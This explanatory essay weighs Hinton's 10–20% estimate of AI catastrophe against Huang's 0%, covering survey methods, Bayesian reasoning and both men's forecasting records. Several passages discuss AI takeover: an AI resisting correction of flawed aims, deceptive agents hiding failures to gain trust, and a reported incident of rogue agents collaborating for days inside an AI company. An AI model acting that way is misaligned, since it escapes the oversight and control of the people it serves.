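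Hinton could have cited other cases of the less capable controlling the more capable, though they offer little reassurance. Some parasites change the behaviour of animals with far larger brains, but they evolved alongside their hosts. Voters and shareholders routinely control people who know much more than they do, but even the cleverest official is roughly as intelligent as the public and can lose an election or go to prison. Hinton is describing a much larger gap in intelligence. In Toronto, he compared the situation to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

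The baby succeeds, he told Zhao, because evolution has strongly shaped the mother's response to it. She cannot bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to the baby, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton therefore wants researchers to work out how to build "maternal instincts" into superintelligent AI, so that it cares more about people than about itself. The AI could rewrite its own code to remove the instinct, but he thinks it would choose not to, just as most mothers would refuse to stop caring about their babies. If one such system turned against people, the others would have to restrain it, because people could not.

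The claim about rewriting code is plausible because an agent that cares about something will avoid changes that would make it stop caring. But the same reasoning applies to bad aims, so if developers instilled something slightly different from care, the system would have reason to resist correction. Using several AI mothers to guard against a rogue one helps only if they don't all share the same fault, and copies of one network would share it.

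Nobody knows how to instil such care. One common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Christiano, who helped develop it, and Hinton both regard it as a temporary fix, according to Field. A model can produce answers that people like without pursuing the goals they intended. Maternal care also doesn't settle what an AI should do when people disagree. Hinton complains that aligning AI with human values is like drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles, because people's values conflict.

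The proposal also changes what counts as success. A baby influences its mother, but she decides where they live and when it goes to bed. If people could never regain control of such decisions, Hinton's good outcome would itself be an AI takeover, though a kind one. He told Zhao that the leaders of big technology companies would dislike the idea because they expect to remain the boss, but other people might object too. Hinton said he had held this view for only a few months and had not read all the literature on it.

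### Could people interrupt the process?

Other critics doubt that an AI system seeking control could get it. B. Ravindran, head of the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, says there is no "clean path from AI development to human extermination". *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'* (Warrier, 2026) quotes him saying that "a long set of decisions" lies between an AI system and any effect in the real world. Someone has to connect the system to equipment, give it permission to act and keep it running, and people could refuse at each step.

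Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed a related argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish capability from power, since a system may be very good at planning and still have no authority over a bank or a power station. Organisations usually adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, so an agent that took its instructions far too literally would fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. They would also rely on familiar safeguards, such as limited permissions, monitoring and audits, so that safety does not depend on giving the AI perfect motives.

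This objection is better than the claim that AI lacks ambition, because it holds even if Hinton is right about subgoals. It also points to a gap in his account. He explains why a system might seek control and how it might persuade one person not to switch it off, but says much less about how it would come to run the farms, factories and armed forces that a lasting takeover would presumably require.

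Hinton could reply that people make all those decisions, and people can be persuaded. Deception also weakens the argument that bad systems will fail early, since an agent that hides its failures may earn undeserved trust. The July incident partly supports both sides. The agents worked together for days inside one of the world's leading AI companies before anyone stopped them, so being able to interrupt them was not enough by itself. But they had no authority over anything people need to live. Companies and governments will decide whether later agents get that authority, and each time they hand over a decision to save time or money, the chain that Ravindran describes gets shorter.

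## Where does Hinton's figure of 10–20% come from?

Hinton's argument that AI could take control contains no percentages. He has been fairly open that 10–20% is a guess, which he adjusts towards the opinions of people he knows.

### The figure since 2023

Hinton was giving figures by 2024, but at first he would not. In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity". He laughed and put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, and added only that it was "not inconceivable".

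| Date | Where | Number | Harm | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS | Between 0 and 100% | AI wiping out humanity | None |
| June 2024 | Session with METR | Above 50% (his own view); 10–20% (allowing for other people's) | "The existential threat" | None |
| December 2024 | BBC radio | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI taking control | "Eventually" |
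| July 2025 | Geneva, with Nicholas Thompson | About 20% | Something catastrophic, then everyone's death | 20 years |
| August 2026 | CNN | 10–20% | "Doom", undefined | None |
| 14 September 2026 | ABC radio, Australia | Well above 1%, well below 99% | Loss of control | None |
| About 22 September 2026 | NDTV | 10–20% | Catastrophic harm | None |
| October 2026 | *The Guardian*, as Constantin reports it | 10–20% | AI wiping out humanity | "The coming decades" |

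Interviewers and journalists supplied some of these details. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Thompson suggested "about 20% in the next 20 years" in Geneva and asked whether that was correct. Hinton answered, "More or less, yes." Using the tiger cub analogy, they then agreed that this meant a 20% chance of the cub eating everyone, not a certainty of it eating a fifth of us. The word "eventually" in the April 2025 row comes from CBS News. Fortune quotes Hinton as saying only that there was a 10–20% chance "that these things will take over".

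The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* repeats the 30-year version of the figure, which comes from the BBC interview. The presenter asked Hinton whether he had changed his earlier estimate of one in ten. He said he hadn't really, then gave 10–20%, although the upper end of that range is double the earlier estimate.

Taken literally, the versions hardly fit together. If the chance of a takeover is 15% and the chance of extinction by takeover is also 15%, every takeover has to end in extinction. That would be a strange belief for Hinton, who hopes for an AI that is in charge and looks after people. More likely, he has one general level of worry and attaches it to whichever version of the harm comes up.

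Hinton's remarks to ABC need not be a retreat from the figure, because he said nearly the same thing to CBS in April 2025 when he gave 10–20%. Wood reports him telling ABC that an honest range lies somewhere well above 1% and well below 99%, and that nobody knows what number to give. Fortune quotes him telling CBS that the chance was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". He added that pretty much all the experts could agree on that, then offered 10–20% as a "wild guess". According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), he gave CNN the same figure in August 2026 and called anybody's estimate of such probabilities a "wild guess".

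So Hinton defends the wide range, and his 10–20% is a guess within it. The range excludes zero but includes both 5% and 60%, which would justify quite different levels of alarm.

### The estimate above 50%

In a question-and-answer session that METR published on video in June 2024, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50 percent". He explained that he doesn't say so because other people think it is lower, and that 10–20% was a plausible figure once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. Some accounts say he privately puts the risk above 50% and lowered his figure out of regard for his colleagues. This is roughly right, except that he gave both numbers in the same answer.

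*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, quotes only the part about 50% and omits Hinton's reason for not using that number. People who quote only the 10–20% omit that his own reasoning led him to a much higher estimate. That estimate may have changed since 2024, but the figures he gave in 2025 and 2026 don't show whether it did, because they don't separate it from the combined one.

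A rough calculation shows how far Hinton deferred to the people he knows. Suppose his own estimate was 50%, theirs averaged 5%, and he ended up at 15%. He would then be giving his own estimate only about 22% of the weight. The 5% is invented, but with any similar number he moved most of the way towards their view.

Deferring like this is sensible if the others are well informed and have thought about the question separately, because their mistakes will partly cancel out. It works less well if they are deferring too. Three colleagues might privately put the risk at 60%, 10% and 5%. If they share their estimates and each starts to announce the average, 25%, a newcomer will hear three experts agree and may take this as strong confirmation, though none of them has learned anything new about AI.

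The people Hinton knows also matter. Elon Musk has given about the same estimate as Hinton, who told CBS he was "in the unfortunate position" of agreeing with him. Yoshua Bengio, who shares the "godfather" title, gave about 20% in 2023. LeCun, the third godfather, has put the chance below 0.01%. The three godfathers' estimates average around 12%, but the highest is more than a thousand times the lowest.

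### Putting a number on something new

Nobody can count past AI takeovers, so an estimate has to come from argument, analogy or other people's opinions.

Bengio's 20% is an example of a figure reached by argument. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives at least 25%, so something else must have lowered his estimate. A reader who thinks one of the steps is less likely can change its probability and see how the result changes. The probabilities are still judgements, though, and Bengio's total includes deliberate misuse by people, whereas Hinton mainly has AI takeover in mind.

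Hinton hasn't offered a breakdown like this in the interviews where he gives his figure, and he seems to doubt that listing the ways a catastrophe could happen would help. When ABC asked how a superintelligent system could do irreparable harm, he mentioned engineered viruses, mass manipulation and attacks on banking, power and water systems, but said there were too many routes to list. If he is right, nobody can calculate the total risk by adding up the risk from each route. He relies more on analogies, which don't imply a particular percentage either.

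This is why both ends of his range are round numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology. People in the labs call such an estimate their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. Scribner points out that some of them mean extinction by "doom", while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

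Published estimates can also influence later ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a survey question about AI catastrophe on 6 November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human researchers. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the explanations the models gave. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect what people have written and how companies trained the models. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, from about 7% at the low end of the price range to 13% at the high end, and Kauk can't say why. Even so, it would be a mistake to count the models as 241 more experts who agree with Hinton.

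### What other experts think

Two weeks before the NDTV interview, some AI researchers went further than Hinton. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic warned on X that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The trade publication Insurance Business headlined its report "AI could make humans extinct say researchers".

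Hubinger's figure sounds like Hinton's but is more alarming, because it covers only extinction, and only within ten years. Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI 'could kill us all'* (2026) is inconsistent about the period, with "by the end of the decade" (about 2030) in the headline and "in the next decade" (to 2036) in the text. Holyrood adds that Hubinger called the current risk "low" and was worried about systems that could improve themselves.

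Two other researchers gave higher numbers on different terms. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. All of these people volunteered their estimates, and researchers who see little danger have less reason to volunteer theirs, so these numbers are a poor guide to what the field thinks.

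Surveys reach some of the less outspoken people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland, reports the views of 272 experts consulted in late 2025. The experts answered the same questions over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's, a process called the Delphi method. They estimated that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk would each have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. In Scribner's chart of the results, dangerous AI capabilities rank highest, at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons, at 21%.

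The 272 experts' percentages, which cover a much shorter period than Hinton's, can't be used to support or contradict his, because he means a far worse catastrophe. The study's examples were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single hurricane can cost $100 billion.

Two surveys from 2026 do not report probability estimates. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could share that policy preference. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above their personal threshold for continuing to push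 for American leadership in the technology. One respondent's threshold might be 1% and another's 30%, so the result shows how many respondents are uncomfortable with the risk but not how large they think it is.

The closest match to Hinton's claim is an older survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked 1,321 of them the question that Kauk later put to the language models: how likely is it that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity? The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The survey predates AI agents that can work on their own for days, so the 5% figure can't be taken as what researchers think now, but it is still useful for seeing how much the method affects the answer.

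### Why the results move

In Kauk's summary of the 2023 answers, the middle 90% range from 0% to 70%. When answers are this spread out, the mean and the median can differ widely. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, almost exactly as in the real survey. Without the two highest answers, the mean would fall to about 4%.

Someone who likes Hinton's figure can therefore truthfully cite the mean to say that AI researchers agree with him, and a critic can just as truthfully cite the median to say that he is two to four times as pessimistic as a typical researcher. The median better describes a typical respondent, but the mean is better for a reader who has no idea which researchers to trust and wants to give each an equal chance of being right.

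The wording of the question matters about as much. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the next 100 years, their mean answer was 14.4% and their median was still 5%. Another group was asked about the same outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so this probability should have been lower. Describing a particular mechanism seems to have made the outcome more believable. This is relevant to Hinton because he nearly always describes one.

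Some researchers object to asking about extinction at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

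In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and coded the replies by hand (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% gave priority to existential risks. Tech Brew (2025) adds that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. The 3% figure is good evidence that extinction was not most researchers' main worry. It doesn't show that they thought the chance was negligible, because a person can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here.

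Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem, because an expert who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably give either answer. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no.

The last difficulty is self-selection, since about 14% of the people AI Impacts invited took part. If many others declined for Dietterich's reason, the survey overstates the field's concern, though worried researchers may also have been too busy to answer. Answers from an audience at Harvard University show how large the effect of self-selection might be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 50.5% for a question adapted from the AI Impacts one, which the audience answered before the event. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but self-selection can't account for the whole difference, because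 the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later.

Even careful forecasters give different estimates depending on their background. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones. The AI specialists finished with a median estimate of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the superforecasters with 0.38%. The specialists knew more about AI, and the superforecasters had better records on ordinary questions, most of which resolve within a year or two, but neither kind of expertise had ever been tested on an event like this one.

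## Does 10–20% contradict 0%?

Hinton and Huang gave numbers for different things. On CBS, Huang ruled out the end of the world by 2030. Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm, by which he mainly means an AI takeover, at 10–20% over a few decades. A person can believe both, just as a doctor can think a 40-year-old smoker has almost no chance of dying of lung cancer this year but a substantial chance of dying of it eventually.

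The end of the world is one kind of catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than catastrophe in general, and it may be much less likely. Huang's number should therefore be lower than Hinton's even if the two men agreed about the risks.

The time periods differ even more. Marcus Williams reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a slowdown, which contradicts Huang's zero. An estimate for the next few decades doesn't necessarily contradict it.

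The two men still disagree, because Huang also rejected Hinton's estimate when Klein put it to him. But Huang gave no number for the longer period, so it is unclear how far apart they are.

### What would 10–20% mean by 2030?

Comparing the figures requires converting Hinton's to the period Huang used. Hinton gave NDTV no deadline, so the calculation below assumes 30 years, as in his 2024 BBC interview.

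It also requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over those years. The simplest is that it is the same every year. If the total risk over H years is P, the chance of getting through all H years safely is 1 − P. The chance of getting through only T of them is then (1 − P) raised to the power T/H, so:

risk over T years = 1 − (1 − P)^(T/H)

September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years. With H = 30, a total risk of 10% gives a risk over those years of 1 − 0.9^(4.3/30), or about 1.5%, and a total risk of 20% gives about 3.1%. These are roughly the chances of tossing six heads and five heads in a row. With the 20-year period that Hinton accepted in Geneva, a total risk of 20% gives 4.7%.

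These are chances of catastrophe. If one catastrophe in three ended the world, the chances of the world ending would be about 0.5% and 1%, compared with Huang's zero.

A constant yearly risk is an odd assumption for Hinton, though, because he is mainly worried about systems much more intelligent than people, and the danger from those should grow as AI improves. The table uses illustrative patterns, none of which Hinton has endorsed, to show how much the result depends on timing.

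| How the risk is spread over 30 years | Risk by the end of 2030 if the total is 10% | Risk by the end of 2030 if the total is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk every year | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Yearly risk doubles every five years | 0.14% | 0.29% |
| No risk until after 2030 | 0% | 0% |
| Half of the total falls before the end of 2030 | 5% | 10% |

Hinton and Huang could both be right if most of the risk comes after 2030. If the yearly risk doubles every five years, someone who accepts Hinton's total would still put the risk by 2030 at zero when rounding to the nearest whole per cent. If a takeover requires systems that nobody will build until after 2030, the risk before then is close to zero however dangerous the later systems are.

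Hinton probably does not see it that way. In October he told *The Guardian* that people are creating "alien beings" and "only have a couple of years to adapt to that", as Constantin reports. Two years from then is late 2028, well within Huang's period. The South Korean news site News Tomato (2026) reports that Hinton warned members of the US Congress in a closed briefing that they could lose control if they did not put safeguards in place within a year.

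Both remarks are deadlines for preparing, and the harm may come long after them. So Hinton could believe that people have until 2028 to get ready and that most of the danger comes in the 2030s. But if he expects the dangerous systems to arrive that soon, he presumably thinks the risk by 2030 is above zero. He has not given an estimate for 2030, which would be more useful than the 10–20% figure for judging his disagreement with Huang.

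### Zero and nearly zero

A chance of zero and a chance of one in a thousand mean nearly the same thing in conversation, but they differ greatly in probability theory. If a person starts at exactly zero, no evidence can raise their estimate.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why:

P(catastrophe | evidence) = P(catastrophe) × P(evidence | catastrophe) / P(evidence)

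The vertical bar means "given". Suppose someone starts with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The formula raises the estimate to about 2%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 29%. If someone starts at zero, the formula multiplies by zero, so the estimate stays at zero. No test result or incident could change that person's mind, even if AI systems had already taken control of power stations.

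Forecasting contests heavily penalize this kind of certainty when it turns out to be wrong. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which bases a forecaster's score on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 0% chance, no number of good forecasts can make up for the loss.

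Huang probably didn't mean a literal zero. People say "there's zero chance" of rain without claiming that no evidence could change their minds. An account of the Klein interview by the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) describes him as objecting to people making the risks of AI mysterious, not as denying that there are any. In the same interview, he promised that Nvidia would shut itself down if it lost control of its technology. He may have had lesser harms in mind, but the promise suggests he thinks something could go badly wrong.

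If he was speaking loosely, "0%" could mean any chance under 0.5%, since all of those round to 0%. Governments should treat risks at the two ends of that range very differently. With about eight billion people alive, a chance of just under 0.5% that everyone dies amounts to about 40 million deaths on average, whereas a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight.

### Is the 10% "not grounded on science"?

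Huang objected that Hinton's figure is "not grounded on science" or on research. Scribner also quotes him as saying that a prediction isn't scientific just because a scientist made it. His objection is hard to dispute as a description of how Hinton got his number, since Hinton himself calls it a wild guess.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the objection much more fully than Huang did. They argue that to convince a sceptic, a forecaster needs past cases, a reliable model or a proven record of good judgement, and that forecasters of AI extinction have none of these.

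They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physics and nuclear test data indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The resulting estimate has a solid basis, even though nobody has ever seen such an impact.

People have tried to estimate the risk from AI using a reference class, a set of similar past cases from which to work out a frequency. They have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that such a count would probably give a very low risk of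 extinction, but would describe current technology and not the future systems people are worried about.

Models are no better a guide to the risk. Some forecasters predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. Even if that turned out to be right, it would not show whether people could control the AI.

That leaves the forecaster's record, which Narayanan and Kapoor examine with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under logarithmic scoring, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the better forecaster would score higher. So someone with an excellent record on elections could still exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold without anyone being able to tell.

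Their last piece of evidence is how much the estimates vary. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at about a hundredth of that or less. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group's estimate was 25% and a sceptical group's was 0.1%. When well-informed people still differ this much after hearing one another's arguments, the evidence can't be settling much.

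All of this is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it also applies to 0%. Nobody has a set of past superintelligent systems that stayed under control, or a tested model that yields zero. Neither Huang's record at forecasting chip sales nor Hinton's Nobel Prize would help them estimate this risk. A reader made a similar point in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asking whether uncertainty doesn't apply in both directions.

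Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, because a government should be able to justify a rule to the people who lose by it. This is a reasonable principle for making laws, but it doesn't make an unknown risk zero, and they don't claim that it does. They want governments to choose policies that would do some good across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one.

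Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a way to see what is missing from both numbers. Instead of one probability, an expert gives three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The ordinary probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, so it leaves ignorance out entirely. Applied to Hinton and Huang, with invented numbers, the method gives this:

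| Position | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10% |
| Unsure 10% | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 10% |
| Confident 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Unsure 0% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0% |

Hinton's remarks about guessing suggest that his position is close to an unsure 10%. Huang sounds confident in 0%, but his complaint that the predictions have no scientific basis supports only an unsure 0%. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one. He concedes that the answers would also be attempts to "quantify the unknowable", so the method should make the numbers clearer but not better.

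Huang's one advantage is that he chose a short period. Researchers can examine today's AI systems, see what equipment they control and track how quickly both are changing. They could reasonably argue that a catastrophe by 2030 is very unlikely, whereas any number for the 2050s depends on machines and institutions that don't exist yet. If Huang had told CBS "very unlikely by 2030", his claim would have been easier to support than Hinton's.

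### The bus with a 10% chance of crashing

Hinton has a point with his bus comparison, because a passenger can refuse to board without predicting a crash. If the chance of a crash is 10%, the bus will most likely arrive safely, but staying off is still sensible.

The usual rule for such decisions is that a precaution is worthwhile when

risk it removes × loss if the harm happens > cost of the precaution

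Suppose a crash would harm a passenger as much as losing £1 million, and a perfectly safe taxi costs £40 more than the bus. If the bus has a 10% chance of crashing, avoiding that risk is worth £100,000, so the passenger should take the taxi. The taxi would still be worthwhile if the risk were only 0.1%, because avoiding it would be worth £1,000. The passenger should choose the bus only if its risk is below 0.004%, or one in 25,000.

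This helps Hinton more than he seems to have noticed. Even if his 10% were a thousand times too high, the passenger should still take the taxi. A rough guess is good enough when the precaution takes little effort and the loss is enormous, so Huang's complaint that the number is unscientific would not matter much.

Now suppose there is no taxi, and the only available precaution is a brake inspection that cuts the risk from 10% to 9%. That one-point reduction is worth up to £10,000, not £100,000. Slowing AI down is more like the inspection than the taxi, because it would presumably leave some of the risk in place. To decide whether a slowdown is worthwhile, we need to know how much it would reduce the risk and what we would give up. Neither Hinton's figure nor Huang's includes that information, except that if the risk were zero, there would be nothing to reduce.

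The rule also becomes unreliable when the loss has no limit. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, so even a tiny risk outweighs every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal hell is too much to risk. They add that a 1% risk to billions of living people would already seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. They therefore object strongly to governments using numbers that have no method behind them.

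Hinton's comparison also makes the risk feel more immediate than his own figure does, because his bus has a 10% chance of crashing on one journey, while his estimate for AI covers decades. A commuter who takes 500 buses a year for 30 years makes 15,000 journeys. For the total risk to be 10%, each journey would need only about a one in 140,000 chance of crashing, and many people would accept that risk without hesitation. Hinton could reply that building superintelligence is a single journey that people can't repeat if it goes wrong. That may well be right, but it is part of what he and Huang disagree about, and the bus comparison doesn't prove it.

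Hinton's comparison leaves out the reason for taking the bus, so staying off it seems to have no downside. Someone with a burst appendix would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing if it were the only way to get to hospital. If AI leads to treatments for diseases that now kill millions of people a year, then delaying it would also result in deaths, and the rule requires counting those deaths against the precaution.

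Staying off the bus can also be dangerous. If one country slows down on its own, a less careful rival may carry on. An AI takeover would also affect people who had never used AI and countries that had refused to build it, whereas a person can avoid a bus crash by not boarding.

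## Have all of Hinton's predictions been wrong?

Huang objected to Hinton's record as well as his number, telling Ezra Klein that "all of his predictions have been wrong". Dina reports that his example was Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He also said of AI doomers in general that "their track record is literally horrible", according to Scribner. 董 reports that Huang said he loves Hinton but hates his predictions.

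As Constantin reports, Hinton replied in *The Guardian* on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. That is a fair defence of the 10–20% figure, but Huang attacked Hinton's judgement using older forecasts, some of which were specific and had deadlines.

### The radiologists

In 2016 Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now" (Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten. That puts the deadline at 2021, or at 2026 if he is given the full ten years.

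Huang has described the forecast as stronger than it was. At the All-In Summit, 龙 reports, he spoke of a prediction that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years. Hinton's forecast was that AI would read scans better than radiologists. But his advice made sense only if he also expected hospitals to need far fewer radiologists, so it is fair to hold him to both claims.

Hinton was too early about what AI could do in radiology, but he had the right idea. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that AI systems now detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and that some draft a preliminary interpretation. Wu adds that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) goes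 further and says that algorithms interpret images much better than people do and that practically all radiologists use AI every day. Both of Dans's claims are sweeping, and the second seems to be an impression rather than a count.

The advice about training was wrong. American programmes offered 1,478 radiology places in 2026, 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026) reports that diagnostic places, for doctors who mainly read scans, rose from 1,210 to 1,241. The remaining places, in interventional radiology, where doctors use imaging to guide procedures such as inserting a catheter, rose from 202 to 237. More than half of the new places were therefore in work that image-reading software does not directly threaten, but diagnostic places increased too.

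Fewer people applied for radiology training in 2026. Fear of AI may have put some of them off, though one year's fall could have many causes. The radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026) reports that programmes still filled 148 of the 156 diagnostic places that begin straight after medical school.

Radiologists remain in demand, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Embracing the Potential of AI in Radiology* (2026) describes rising numbers of scans and a shortage of staff. The shortage of 600 workers in the headline of Jones's article is a separate shortage of the technologists who operate scanners in the San Francisco Bay Area.

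Dans thinks Hinton understood the technology but not the job. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's symptoms and history, decide on further tests and talk to other doctors. Meanwhile, ageing populations and better scanners have greatly increased the number of images. Huang similarly told Klein that AI automates tasks while the purpose of the job stays the same, so radiologists handle more cases, and hospitals earn more and want more radiologists.

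This depends on how much work the AI saves. Suppose, using invented figures, that the number of scans rises by 40% and AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each by 20%. Total reading time still rises by 12%, because 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12. If AI instead cut the time per scan by 90%, total reading time would fall to 14% of its original level. The past ten years have been good for radiologists, but the next ten may not be if AI saves much more of their time.

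Hinton has conceded part of this. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) presents him as admitting that his job predictions were wrong. Hinton's own account understates his error, because his advice about how many doctors to train was about jobs, not only image analysis. An American who began radiology training in 2016 would have finished in about 2021, so if training programmes had followed his advice, today's shortage of radiologists would be worse.

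### Marking both men's forecasts

Judging a forecast requires a deadline and a recognisable outcome. The table applies this test to some of each man's best-known forecasts, including two of Hinton's that had no deadline. "General AI" means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. A different selection of forecasts could change the tally.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Mark in December 2026 |
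|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, from the 1970s | Neural networks will work | No date | Right |
| Hinton, 2015 | Computers will have common sense within a decade | 2025 | Mostly right |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI will read scans better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Wrong for 2021, partly right by 2026 |
| Hinton, 2016 | Hospitals won't need newly trained radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Wrong |
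| Hinton, May 2023 | General AI in 5 to 20 years | 2028–2043 | Not yet due |
| Hinton, as he recalled in 2026 | Rogue agents will talk to each other | No date | Happened |
| Huang, January 2017 | Nvidia and Audi will put a highly automated car on the road | 2020 | Wrong |
| Huang, October 2017 | Fully autonomous cars on the road within four years | 2021 | Partly right |
| Huang, November 2023 | General AI within five years | 2028 | Not yet due |
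| Huang, January 2025 | Very useful quantum computers in 15 to 30 years | 2040–2055 | Not yet due |
| Huang, September 2026 | No glut of AI chips in the next two or three years | 2028–2029 | Not yet due |
| Huang, September 2026 | The world will not end by 2030 | 2030 | Not yet due |

The first row is enough to show that not all of them were wrong, since Nvidia's AI business exists because Hinton was right about neural networks. A strict marker would still give him no credit for that forecast, because it had no deadline and so could never fail. His 2015 forecast about common sense, made to *The Guardian*, did have a deadline. He never defined the term, but by 2025 chatbots could handle most everyday questions that the programs of 2015 could not.

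In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that he had until recently expected general AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. Two months later he estimated 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Huang said at the All-In Summit that general AI had already arrived, although he defended this with narrow examples such as the self-driving car. If Huang is right, Hinton's 2023 forecast was wrong because it put general AI too far in the future, which doesn't support calling him an alarmist.

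Hinton told *The Guardian* that people had recently dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The attack on Hugging Face supports his claim and counts against the people who said this couldn't happen. It is weaker evidence of Hinton's own accuracy as a forecaster, because he did not point to a dated forecast of his own.

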